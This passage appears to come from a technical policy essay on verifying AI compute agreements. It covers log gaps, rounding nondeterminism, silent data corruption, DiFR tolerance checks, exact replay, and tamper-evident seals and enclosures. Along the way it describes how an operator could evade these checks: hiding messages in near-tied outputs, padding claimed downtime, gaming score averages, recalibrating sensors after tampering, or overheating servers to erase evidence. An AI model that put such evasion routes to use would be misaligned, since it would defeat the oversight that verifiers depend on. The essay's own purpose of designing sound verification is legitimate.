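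Lost data is different because the operator can prevent it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers lose data in crashes, describes a 2007 test at the physics laboratory CERN in which about 1.2 bytes in every billion became permanently corrupted. At that rate, an operator storing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would lose about 1.2 megabytes. One wrong bit makes a record fail its hash check, but the operator has the hashes, so it can check its archive regularly and repair nearly all such damage from a second copy. Cankaya's rule that missing data counts as an outright failure therefore seems fair, especially since an operator with something to hide would much rather lose a record than produce it.

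### How often honest logs break off

Most interruptions will come from ordinary breakdowns. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 report, which *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* summarises. At the same rate per chip, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day, or 1,400 in a 30-day month.

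Two other published figures illustrate the uncertainty. The same paper cites a projection, based on Meta's production clusters, that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unreliable network links, cites a 3,000-GPU cluster that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best.

| Published figure | Scaled to 100,000 chips for 30 days |
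|---|---|
| 3,000 GPUs: one failure every 56.6 hours at best | About 420 |
| 16,384 H100s: 419 interruptions in 54 days | About 1,400 |
| 131,072 GPUs: one failure every 14 minutes (projected) | About 2,400 |

The scaling assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, and the sources may define a failure differently. A drafter could reasonably plan for 400 to 2,500 failures a month until data from the monitored fleet are available.

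Interrupted logs would far outnumber faults, because chips in a training run work in step and one failure can stop all of them. If the fleet consisted of six runs the size of Meta's, each chip would stop about 230 times a month, and about 1,400 faults would cause some 23 million breaks in the logs. The verifier should therefore group breaks that begin at the same moment in the same run and ask the operator for one explanation that names the failed part. It should ask separately about a chip whose log breaks off while the rest of its run continues, because either a spare has replaced the chip or the chip was doing something else.

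The length of the gaps matters as well as their number. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* estimates that a cluster like Meta's loses 8–17% of its training time to recovery after failures. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, even 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips working full time. At the H100 speed that Shavit uses, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, those chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month, twice the EU's threshold for a high-impact model. An operator could not easily use scattered minutes of real downtime, but it could hide other work by exaggerating how long each recovery took. The verifier should add up the claimed downtime and check a sample of it against the power readings.

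Different components fail in different ways. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a comparison of the H100 with the older A100, attributes more than 99% of 63,253 recorded errors to four types:

- memory errors that the GPU failed to contain
- errors in the unit that manages memory addresses
- errors on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs
- time-outs of the GSP, a small processor on the GPU that runs management firmware

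More than 99% of GSP errors leave the GPU in a state where any job on it fails. If the logging firmware ran on the GSP, the log would stop along with the chip, with no last entry to explain why. NVLink errors occurred about once every 1,415 hours per server, and 14% of them affected two or more GPUs, but many did not stop the work. If an operator claims that an NVLink error caused a gap in the log, an error in the server's own records is therefore only weak support.

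According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, an H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100, so base rates from the A100 could make honest H100 operators look suspicious. The paper also gives a monthly failure rate of 0.057% for the links between servers and their nearest switch at the Chinese company Alibaba. If each of 100,000 chips had one such link, 57 links would fail in a month. A failed link interrupts the record made by a network tap, even though the chip behind it may be working.

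### Why an honest calculation can give different numbers

Even a complete log may not reproduce, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but also round, and they split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, so a different split can change the last digits.

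The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on batch size, the number of requests it processes together. Software uses the batch size to choose a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and different kernels add in different orders. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so a chatbot's answer can vary very slightly with demand.

The differences are usually small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in software that turns text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the results by at most about 10<sup>−7</sup> with 32-bit numbers and 10<sup>−4</sup> with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. With one 8-bit format, the change was as much as 0.03. But even a small difference can change which word a model picks, and then the rest of the text changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers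 gave a model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, although the model always picked the most likely next word.

A verifier cannot check a log by repeating the calculation and comparing hashes, because a rounding difference of 10<sup>−7</sup> in the result gives an unrelated hash. It must first confirm that the operator's stored data matches the logged hash exactly. Rounding cannot explain a mismatch at this step, because nobody has recalculated anything. The verifier then repeats the calculation and checks whether the result is close enough to the stored data.

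The second check is harder for training, because each step starts from the result of the last and small differences grow. Shavit's scheme limits this by using checkpoints, full copies of the weights that the operator saves along the way. Inspectors start from one checkpoint, repeat *k* training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint:

‖*W<sub>i+k</sub>* − *W′<sub>i+k</sub>*‖ < ε

Here *W* is the operator's checkpoint, *W′* is the inspectors' result, and ε is the tolerance, which must grow with the number of steps. Researchers have found ways to pass an early version of this test with a false training history, and Shavit considers a secure version an unsolved problem.

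### Silent data corruption

A hardware fault can also make a chip give an incorrect result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. GPUs protect much of their memory with error-correcting codes, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that the codes do not catch these faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes the corruption to faults in circuits without this protection.

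The cause is often a defect that was present from the start. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of faulty machines that a cloud company had taken out of service, finds that most silent data corruption in large-scale training comes from defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long stress. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that heavy AI workloads can activate defects in chips that would pass the manufacturer's tests. An operator could buy a chip in good faith, see it pass every inspection, and still find wrong entries in its log a year later.

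*LLM-PRISM* also reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in the same 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's rate would mean about 20 events a month in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A separate analysis of Meta's machines, reported in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, found silent corruption in about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, the same fleet would have 12 or 13 affected machines, assuming eight GPUs to a machine. These figures count only the corruption that somebody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

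When a faulty chip miscalculates, the log accurately records the wrong result, so the hash matches the stored weights but a healthy chip can't reproduce them. The pattern of failures across a training run may reveal the cause. Inspectors start each test from the operator's own checkpoint, so a single error affects only the stretch in which it happened. The next stretch starts from the corrupted weights and reproduces normally. One failed stretch between good ones is consistent with a temporary fault. If most stretches fail, a temporary fault can't be the explanation. The operator may have given false data, used different software from what it declared, or used a chip that was faulty throughout.

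Inspectors can also repeat the calculation on the suspect chip and on others of the same model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that separate GPUs of the same model produced bit-identical results under the same conditions. If the suspect chip disagrees with the others and repeats its logged error, a defect is by far the most likely explanation. If it now calculates correctly, the test is inconclusive, because a defect may appear only at the original temperature or under the original workload.

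Records made at the time help in such cases. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes a lightweight detector that looks for suspicious updates to the weights during training. An operator that ran one could report a suspected corruption the same day, before knowing whether the verifier would check the affected log entry. Such a report deserves more credit than an explanation offered after a failed check.

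### How much difference to tolerate

A verifier who cannot expect identical numbers has to choose a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called DiFR ("divergence from reference") for checking inference, the use of a finished model. The basic version works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time.

Models normally choose each token partly at random. In DiFR, the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, so any disagreement comes from the calculation. The verifier runs the recorded answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. The score is zero if that is the recorded token, and otherwise it is the margin by which the verifier's choice beat the recorded one. Rounding differences can change the choice only between tokens that were almost tied, so they give small scores, while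 a different model gives larger ones. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which it sets using answers from trusted machines.

In honest use, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then changed the set-up in ways that a dishonest or careless provider might. They measured detection by AUC, on which 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered results, at a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. When they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, DiFR scored above 0.999 with only 300 tokens. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of DiFR compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it requires the operator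 to store extra data while the model runs.

These results are good, but they depend on which equipment and configurations the verifier counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds with a mixture of GPU types and configurations, as a verifier would have to if operators used different equipment. This made little difference for two of the three models, but for the third it widened the range of honest scores so much that the standard test could no longer reliably detect two small changes, one of them a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. The verifier detected both changes when it used the same equipment and software as the operator.

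One honest configuration, which ran the third model in different software, deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group. The parties to an agreement would have to negotiate whether to count such software as honest. Excluding it would lead the verifier to accuse honest operators who used it, while including it would make the tolerance wide enough to hide a real change to the model.

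A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for routine audits. In 3,200 checks of an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, the verifier would catch about three false records and raise about 32 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but each check would need more tokens to remain as sensitive. Training has the same problem. If inspectors made one check on each of the 770 chips in Shavit's example and wrongly rejected 1% of honest results, they would accuse an honest operator about eight times a year.

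A loose tolerance makes cheating harder to detect. Cankaya's bit-exact paper points out that an operator could hide messages in the choice between almost equal outputs, or add undeclared requests to a batch and blame the altered numbers on rounding. A cheater can also match the honest model's average score. Karvonen and colleagues did this against a simpler test, which measures only how probable the recorded tokens are. They compressed a model and adjusted its randomness until the average scores matched, after which the test did little better than chance. DiFR still detected the change because the shared seed leaves so few acceptable tokens.

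Some innocent mismatches exceed any sensible tolerance. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most likely token. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A verifier would have been right to raise an alarm, and an operator would then need to show that the bug affected every server with the same software and that the mismatches stopped when engineers fixed it.

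### Exact replay and its cost

Tolerances are necessary only if nobody can predict the rounding. Cankaya argues that it is predictable in nearly all cases, and that the numbers look random only because nobody has recorded the conditions. In the bit-exact paper's experiments, repeated runs on the same GPU model with the same software and settings gave identical results. The one exception was a group of kernels for models stored in certain compressed integer formats. These kernels let many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Switching to another kernel made the same model's results repeatable, so an agreement could prohibit the unpredictable kernels.

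Cankaya's system overview lists what the operator would have to record so that the verifier can reconstruct the order of the additions:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format in which the operator ran them
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so logging it adds one whole number per pass. At 50 passes a second and four bytes per number, that would be about 17 megabytes a day, which is negligible for a data centre.

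The verifier can repeat the calculation on the same type of GPU. It can also use a program Cankaya wrote that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so it does not have to trust a GPU. The program reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, to the last bit. Cankaya has not optimised it for speed, and frontier models are far larger than Qwen 3 4B. The replay speed the parties need depends mainly on how many samples they check.

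Other engineers have solved the problem on the operator's side with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to Cankaya, a version by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reduces throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own version adds very little overhead.

| Method | Cost to the operator | Innocent mismatches that remain |
|---|---|---|
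| Tolerance (DiFR) | None for the token version, apart from sharing random seeds | Differences between honest set-ups, software bugs and hardware faults |
| Kernels unaffected by batch size | About 20% of throughput in one version, very little according to DeepSeek | Undeclared software or GPU types, and hardware faults |
| Exact replay | One number per pass, plus a record of equipment and software | Errors in the record, and hardware faults |

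Exact replay leaves some plausible deniability, although Cankaya claims that it removes all of it from the numbers and turns the check into a simple pass or fail. Silent corruption and mistakes in the record would still cause innocent failures. If the operator recorded a batch of 32 and the result reproduces only with a batch of 33, the logging software may have miscounted, or the operator may have slipped in an undeclared request, which is one of the evasions Cankaya wants to prevent. A miscount should recur on every server with the same software, which the verifier can check.

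Exact replay can also miss a hidden request. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. Batch size made no difference when the model was reading a text of more than about 4,000 tokens, and the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the results. In those conditions, an extra request would not change the results, so the verifier would have to find it some other way, for example by comparing the work that the operator declared with the capacity of its chips. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay only for inference, so checks on training would still need a tolerance for now.

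Still, exact replay would leave far fewer mismatches to explain, and their distribution would be better evidence of the cause. With 12 or 13 faulty machines among 12,500, even if every result from those machines were wrong, 3,200 random checks would find only about three errors, all from the same few machines. Latent defects cause errors only intermittently, so the real number would be lower. Mismatches that began with a software update and affected every server that received it would suggest a bug. If mismatches followed one customer or project from machine to machine, neither faulty hardware nor a software bug would fit, and the verifier would have good reason to ask what that customer or project was running.

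## Broken seals and tamper alarms

Attestation reports and usage logs depend on keys and counters inside the chip, which the operator keeps in its own building. Only a physical barrier can stop the operator from reaching those parts unnoticed. The simplest barrier is a passive seal, which shows marks of tampering that an inspector can find later. A sensing enclosure continuously monitors itself and raises an alarm when a reading changes. A responding enclosure also automatically erases its keys or disables the chip. The three differ in how much evidence remains after a seal breaks or an alarm goes off.

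| Device | What a bad signal shows | Innocent causes | What remains to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive seal | The seal broke at some time since the last inspection | Repairs, careless fitting, worn wire or adhesive | The seal, the server and everything in it |
| Sensing enclosure | A reading crossed a threshold at a known time | Temperature, fans, vibration, ageing | The enclosure, the chip and the recorded readings |
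| Responding enclosure | The device has stopped signing or working | All of the above, plus an empty battery or a cold journey | The enclosure and a dead chip, without its keys |

### Seals that inspectors check later

The IAEA has long used a metal seal to close containers of nuclear material. An inspector threads a wire through the fastening and locks the ends inside a small metal cap. The agency photographs random scratches inside the cap before use. On a later visit, the inspector removes the seal and sends it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. If the patterns differ, somebody has replaced the seal. A fibre-optic seal lets the inspector check it on the spot. Closing it cuts some strands of a plastic cable at random, and the intact strands produce a pattern of light that the inspector photographs on each visit.

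A similar seal could join the lid of an AI server to its case. A technician might break it while replacing a fan, or a cable might catch it when somebody slides the server out of the rack. An adhesive seal may peel off because the installer stuck it to a dusty surface, or because the metal beneath it heated and cooled every day for a year. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens in data centres.

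Repairs alone would break many seals. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs is expected to need about 450 replacements a year, each of which would require opening a server. An agreement could require the operator to declare each opening in advance and have a camera or a representative of the verifier record it. Inspectors would then have to explain only the seals that broke without a declaration. This procedure would delay urgent repairs, so the rule would probably need an exception for them, which a cheater would also use.

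A passive seal also does not record when it broke. If inspectors visit twice a year and find a broken seal, the operator has to account for everything that happened to the server in the past six months. The IAEA also has electronic seals, which send pulses of light through a fibre loop and record the time whenever the loop opens or closes. Inspectors can then look up who was in the room at that time.

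### Enclosures with an electrical fingerprint

Makers of hardware security modules, the devices that banks use to protect cryptographic keys, have built tamper-sensing enclosures for decades. In the classic design, a plastic film printed with a fine conductive mesh surrounds the circuit board. A circuit inside measures the mesh and sets off an alarm if a drill cuts one of the mesh's tracks. The circuit must keep measuring without external power, so the module needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) argues that the battery makes the module less robust, rules out long storage and causes problems in shipping. It also notes that a circuit running on so little power is poorly suited to sensitive measurements.

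*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes a cover that needs no battery. It uses the small differences that manufacturing leaves in every mesh. When the module starts, it measures 128 differences in capacitance (the ability to store electric charge) between pairs of tracks and calculates a key from them, which it does not store. If somebody has drilled through the cover, the capacitances change, so the module calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt its data.

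Temperature also changes the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a "dilemma" in which such an enclosure has to react to attacks but tolerate changes in its environment. The usual solution is to round the measurements coarsely and correct a limited number of errors. But the module will also correct those errors when an attacker causes them, so they won't reveal the tampering.

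Immler and colleagues put one measuring board and three covers in a climate chamber and varied the temperature from −20 °C to +60 °C. The temperature changes typically disturbed fewer than five of the 128 values. They also drilled holes in other covers and sometimes reconnected the cut tracks with thin copper wire.

| What happened to the cover | Values disturbed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Temperature between −20 °C and +60 °C | Typically fewer than five |
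| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 |
| 5 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 18 |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 8 |

An unrepaired hole is easy to tell from a change in the weather, but a small hole that a skilled attacker has repaired produces readings much closer to those caused by harmless changes. Immler and colleagues point out that an attacker would work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover, because the whole error allowance could then hide the damage. A second measurement, of each track's total capacitance, still revealed the repaired holes.

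The pattern of the disturbance is better evidence of the cause than its size. Warming the cover shifted the total capacitances together, whereas a hole changed the values on the tracks it cut, so the readings gave a rough location for the damage. An inspector could therefore often tell heat from drilling with the raw readings, but not if told only that the module calculated the wrong key.

The ageing test was less complete and left out the measuring circuit, so it doesn't show how the circuit would drift. Immler and colleagues repeatedly exposed covers to 90 °C and 85% humidity, drying them at up to 110 °C in between. Most values returned almost exactly to where they had started. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which had not yet been secured with resin. Some new covers also gave unusual readings, which they attribute to tiny cracks from bending the flaps during assembly. Under an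 agreement, such a crack would be a supply-chain defect that might show up only months after delivery.

### Radio sensing and the problem of a fan

A mesh has to fit closely around a circuit board, which is difficult for a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses radio waves instead. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travel from one to the other. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting a metal object changes the result. The system compares each reading with a reference taken when the server was known to be intact and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

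Running a server changes the readings. When Staat and colleagues plugged in a server, started it and gave it work, the readings jumped at each stage as fans started and parts warmed up. So before the test, they took 300 readings at varying workloads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most. For the next ten days, they switched the processors between idle and full load about every three hours while a robot repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the case. With a threshold that gave no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With commercial radio chips that cost less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

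Staat and colleagues saw no false alarms partly because they chose the threshold so that no normal reading exceeded it. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 a day. At that rate, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would produce 3,750 false alarms a day. Staat and colleagues also did not test the effects of years of ageing or of the cold, humidity, vibration and shocks of shipping. They suggest renewing the reference gradually to follow slow drift, but note that researchers still need to study how attackers could exploit this.

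A later experiment, reported in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025), shows the trade-off more clearly. It used a thinner needle, 0.3 millimetres across, and a much narrower band of frequencies, which would be easier to license. The researchers inserted the needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer, with a fan either off or running. They also fitted a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch individually, and looked for a setting at which the moving fan hardly affected the signal.

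| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings | Running | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | Running | Raised to allow for fan | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | Running | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | Running | Raised to allow for fan | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings, the system either raised false alarms because of the fan or missed three-quarters of the needles. Tuning the reflectors removed most of this problem, so better engineering can reduce both error rates at once. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% would still be far too high for a device that acts on its own. At one reading a second, with independent errors, it would raise a false alarm every 42 seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would lengthen that to about 20 hours. But real errors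 are not independent, because a fan that has developed a wobble affects every reading, and a longer wait also gives an intruder more time.

### Sensors that drift

Sensors on the chip itself can detect other forms of interference, such as somebody manipulating its voltage or clock, but their readings also change with age. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage, pausing at intervals to read the sensors at 25 °C. The reading from one sensor, which measures how far a signal gets through a chain of circuits in a fixed time, fell 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4 steps. The reading from another, based on the speed of an oscillating circuit, fell only 2.6%. For both, more than three-quarters of the change came in the first 100 hours.

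A manufacturer that set the alarm threshold on a brand-new chip would therefore set it just before the fastest drift. Running each chip for some days before setting the threshold would avoid much of the problem. The number of days needed is unclear, because the experiment tested a single chip under harsher conditions than is normal in a data centre.

The reading from the chip's built-in thermometer rose from 30.5 °C to 36.5 °C over the first 14 hours of ageing, although the chamber was at 25 °C for every measurement. Cetin and colleagues could not tell whether the thermometer had drifted or the chip was really getting warmer. From 36 hours on, the thermometer returned a zero, which translates to −273.15 °C. An inspector could tell from this impossible value that the sensor or the circuit that reads it was faulty, but not what caused the fault. The earlier, less extreme readings would have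 been harder to judge.

Cetin and colleagues also placed 79 of the delay sensors across another chip and varied the temperature from 0 °C to 80 °C. Heat sped up some sensors and slowed others, so a single temperature correction would not suit them all. The parties would therefore have to agree on how the devices recalibrate themselves, because an operator who could choose the timing could recalibrate after tampering, making the tampered state the new baseline.

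### Erasing keys whatever the cause

Designers of security modules have mostly not tried to distinguish tampering from malfunction. Under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, a module with environmental failure protection monitors its temperature and supply voltage, and shuts down or immediately erases its unprotected secrets when either leaves the normal range. It does not have to determine whether an attacker or a broken air conditioner was responsible. Level 4, the highest of the standard's four security levels, requires this protection, but at level 3 a manufacturer may instead show by testing that extreme conditions don't compromise the module.

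Erasing keys in response to unusual temperatures or voltages makes sense for a bank. Attackers do use extreme cold and abnormal voltages, a stolen key can cost millions, and the bank can keep a backup of its keys and buy another module. But stronger protection also causes more erasures when no one is attacking. Immler and colleagues compared two certificates for the same Hewlett-Packard module, one at level 3 and one at level 4 of the older standard FIPS 140-2. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a certain range.

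IBM (2021) describes the consequences in the installation manual for its 4769 security module, a card that fits into a server. NIST's *Certificate #4079* lists the card at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, though the certificate is now historical because the standard has expired. IBM installs a device key in each card at the factory. If "tampering or accident" triggers any of the sensors, the card erases this key and is permanently inoperable. Removing the battery power has the same effect. IBM therefore specifies limits for every stage of the card's life:

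| | Temperature | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | +5 °C to +40 °C | 8–85% |
| In storage | +1 °C to +60 °C | 5–80% |
| In shipping | −34 °C to +60 °C | 5–100% |

These limits are wide enough for most journeys, but a lorry parked overnight in northern Canada in January can get colder than −34 °C. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because conditions in transit often exceed those the modules were built for. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, which covers a newer model, states that protection against power and temperature manipulation is active from the time of manufacture.

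Suppose a batch of AI chips with this type of protection arrived dead. The cold might have killed them, or somebody might have opened them on the way, and the dead chips could not be used to tell which. An agreement could require a sealed recorder in each crate to log temperature and shocks independently of the chips. If the recorder had logged −40 °C and every chip in the crate had failed, an accident would be the likely explanation. If only one chip had failed and the crate had never got colder than 10 °C, the failure would need another explanation.

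An empty battery is easier to assess because the hardware warns of it in advance. The IBM 4769 issues a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts and treats the battery as dead below 2.0 volts. Its manual explains how to change the batteries without erasing the key. If the verifier also received the warnings, a dead battery would be a much weaker excuse for an operator who had ignored them for weeks.

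### Why AI servers are harder to protect

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how to adapt such enclosures to AI chips. They want the adapted enclosures to raise false alarms only rarely and to have little effect on the hardware's reliability, but they do not quantify either goal. Both goals are much harder to meet in an AI server than in a payment module.

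Heat is the most obvious difference. IBM's card draws at most about 23 watts, while Nvidia's B200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. The enclosure must let this heat out without letting a probe in. If the enclosure runs between the chip and the cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio sensing to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they propose a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

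Each of these solutions could bring new false alarms. Dust collecting in the foam would affect the radio signal as a change in the foam's shape would. Water absorbs radio waves at the relevant frequencies, so air bubbles or a change in flow might look like an intrusion. The published radio experiments used a server and a desktop computer with fans, and do not show whether these false alarms would occur.

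AI servers also change state more often than payment modules, which can stay at a steady temperature for years. A training run heats thousands of chips at once, and they cool whenever it stops. Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because nobody can know what happened while the sensors were off. An enclosure built on this principle needs its own battery, or every power cut in the data centre would invalidate its record. The battery would also age faster beside a 1,200-watt chip than in a cool room.

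Frequent repair may be the biggest problem. Once the maker has sealed Immler and colleagues' cover with resin, even the legitimate owner can't open it to service the parts. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosing one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but it is also more likely to contain something that breaks. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45% a year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 3.5% chance of needing at least one replaced within a year, and a rack with 72 GPUs has a 28% chance, counting only the GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures, though this works better in some network layouts than in others.

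A radio system has an advantage here, because a technician can open the case, make the repair and record a new reference. But the new reference describes whatever is in the case at that moment, including anything the technician has added. The verifier would therefore have to be present for the repair, or at least examine the open server, before accepting the new reference.

Nobody has yet shown that an enclosure can be as reliable as a large fleet would need. If the parties could accept one chip a week destroyed by mistake among 100,000, each enclosure would have to average about 1,900 years between false alarms. To support that figure, engineers would need about 5,800 device-years of operation without a false alarm, for instance 5,800 enclosures running for a year. The ten-day radio test covered one server. Accelerated ageing can shorten such a trial, but it does not reproduce careless handling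 by technicians.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices, checking among other things that a device disables itself when somebody tampers with it. The parties would also have to test whether devices keep working when nobody tampers with them, which takes far more devices and more time.

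### Evidence lost through self-erasure

Once a tamper-responding enclosure has erased its signing key, it can no longer prove what its sensors measured. If it also erased the key it used to encrypt its records, nobody can read them, and the verifier has only the dead chip and the operator's explanation to go on.

An operator whose tampering would be visible to an inspector could deliberately let the server room overheat, so that the enclosure erased its records, and then blame the cooling system. Outsiders could also trigger a tamper response. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio system would do so, and they conclude that the attacker gains nothing. That is true of a thief who wants the data, but a saboteur who wants the agreement to collapse would gain from disabling a room full of chips and making the verifier suspicious. The metal case does make jamming more difficult.

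How much a tamper response destroys depends on its design. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. A designer can build in thousands of tiny antifuses, which make a permanent connection when a high voltage reaches them, and arrange the circuits so that the chip works only with the original pattern of connections. A capacitor can send a surge through the chip and burn out sensitive parts. A more experimental method uses a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, to destroy the chip's surface. Antifuses should do the least damage to other evidence, but they have to be designed into the chip from the beginning. A capacitor is easier to add to existing chips, so a hurried agreement might rely on a method that also damages the evidence.

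Some evidence can survive the erasure of a chip's key if it leaves the device beforehand. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one. The signal could also include the temperature, the voltage and the enclosure's latest readings. Since the chip would have signed these messages while it still had its key, they would remain credible afterwards. If the readings from the chip and its neighbouring servers moved slowly towards the limit over two hours, a cooling failure would be likely. If one chip's readings jumped while the rest of the rack stayed normal, inspectors would look for a hole or a failed sensor.

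The parties could also respond more mildly to ambiguous cases. FIPS 140-3 lets a module shut down instead of erasing its secrets when the temperature or voltage is abnormal. An enclosure could shut down in abnormal heat or cold, which have many innocent causes, and erase its keys only when its mesh is cut. But a chip that has shut down still contains its key, and an attacker who works at low temperatures may be able to extract it.

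Aarne and Petrie mention another option for states that do not trust each other's designs: nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. This would also help with attribution. If the inner enclosure detected a hole and the outer one was intact, a faulty sensor would be a more plausible explanation than a drill. Two enclosures would produce about twice as many false alarms, unless the chip disabled itself only when both detected tampering, but then an attacker would have to defeat only one of them.

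Many agreements do not need hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what chips have done. They think self-disablement is needed only when a party must guarantee how its chips will behave in future, because a state could otherwise break the enclosures openly and use the chips as it liked. Parties that want only verification could therefore choose an enclosure that records an intrusion and leaves everything else intact for inspectors.

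### How far inspection after the fact can go

Shavit's scheme relies on this kind of inspection. Against a covert adversary, the chips do not have to withstand tampering as long as inspectors would probably notice it afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips, with protections such as seals, special packaging and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. It adds that they help detect violators but do not prevent tampering, so they need to be backed by enforcement. Baker and colleagues would inspect chips at random unless the chips were tamper-proof. They suggest protected server enclosures and tamper-evident cameras as additional layers.

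Random inspection works well against large-scale tampering. Suppose inspectors examine the 770 chips a year from Shavit's example, in a fleet of 100,000, and recognise every tampered one. If the operator has tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one in a year. If it has tampered with 100, their chance is 54%. If they recognise only half of the tampered chips they examine, the chances fall to 98% and 32%.

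However, a few compromised chips may be enough to do serious harm. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of the protected system. Inspecting a sample of chips would almost certainly miss that device, and even if an inspector later found the broken seal, the model would already have been taken.

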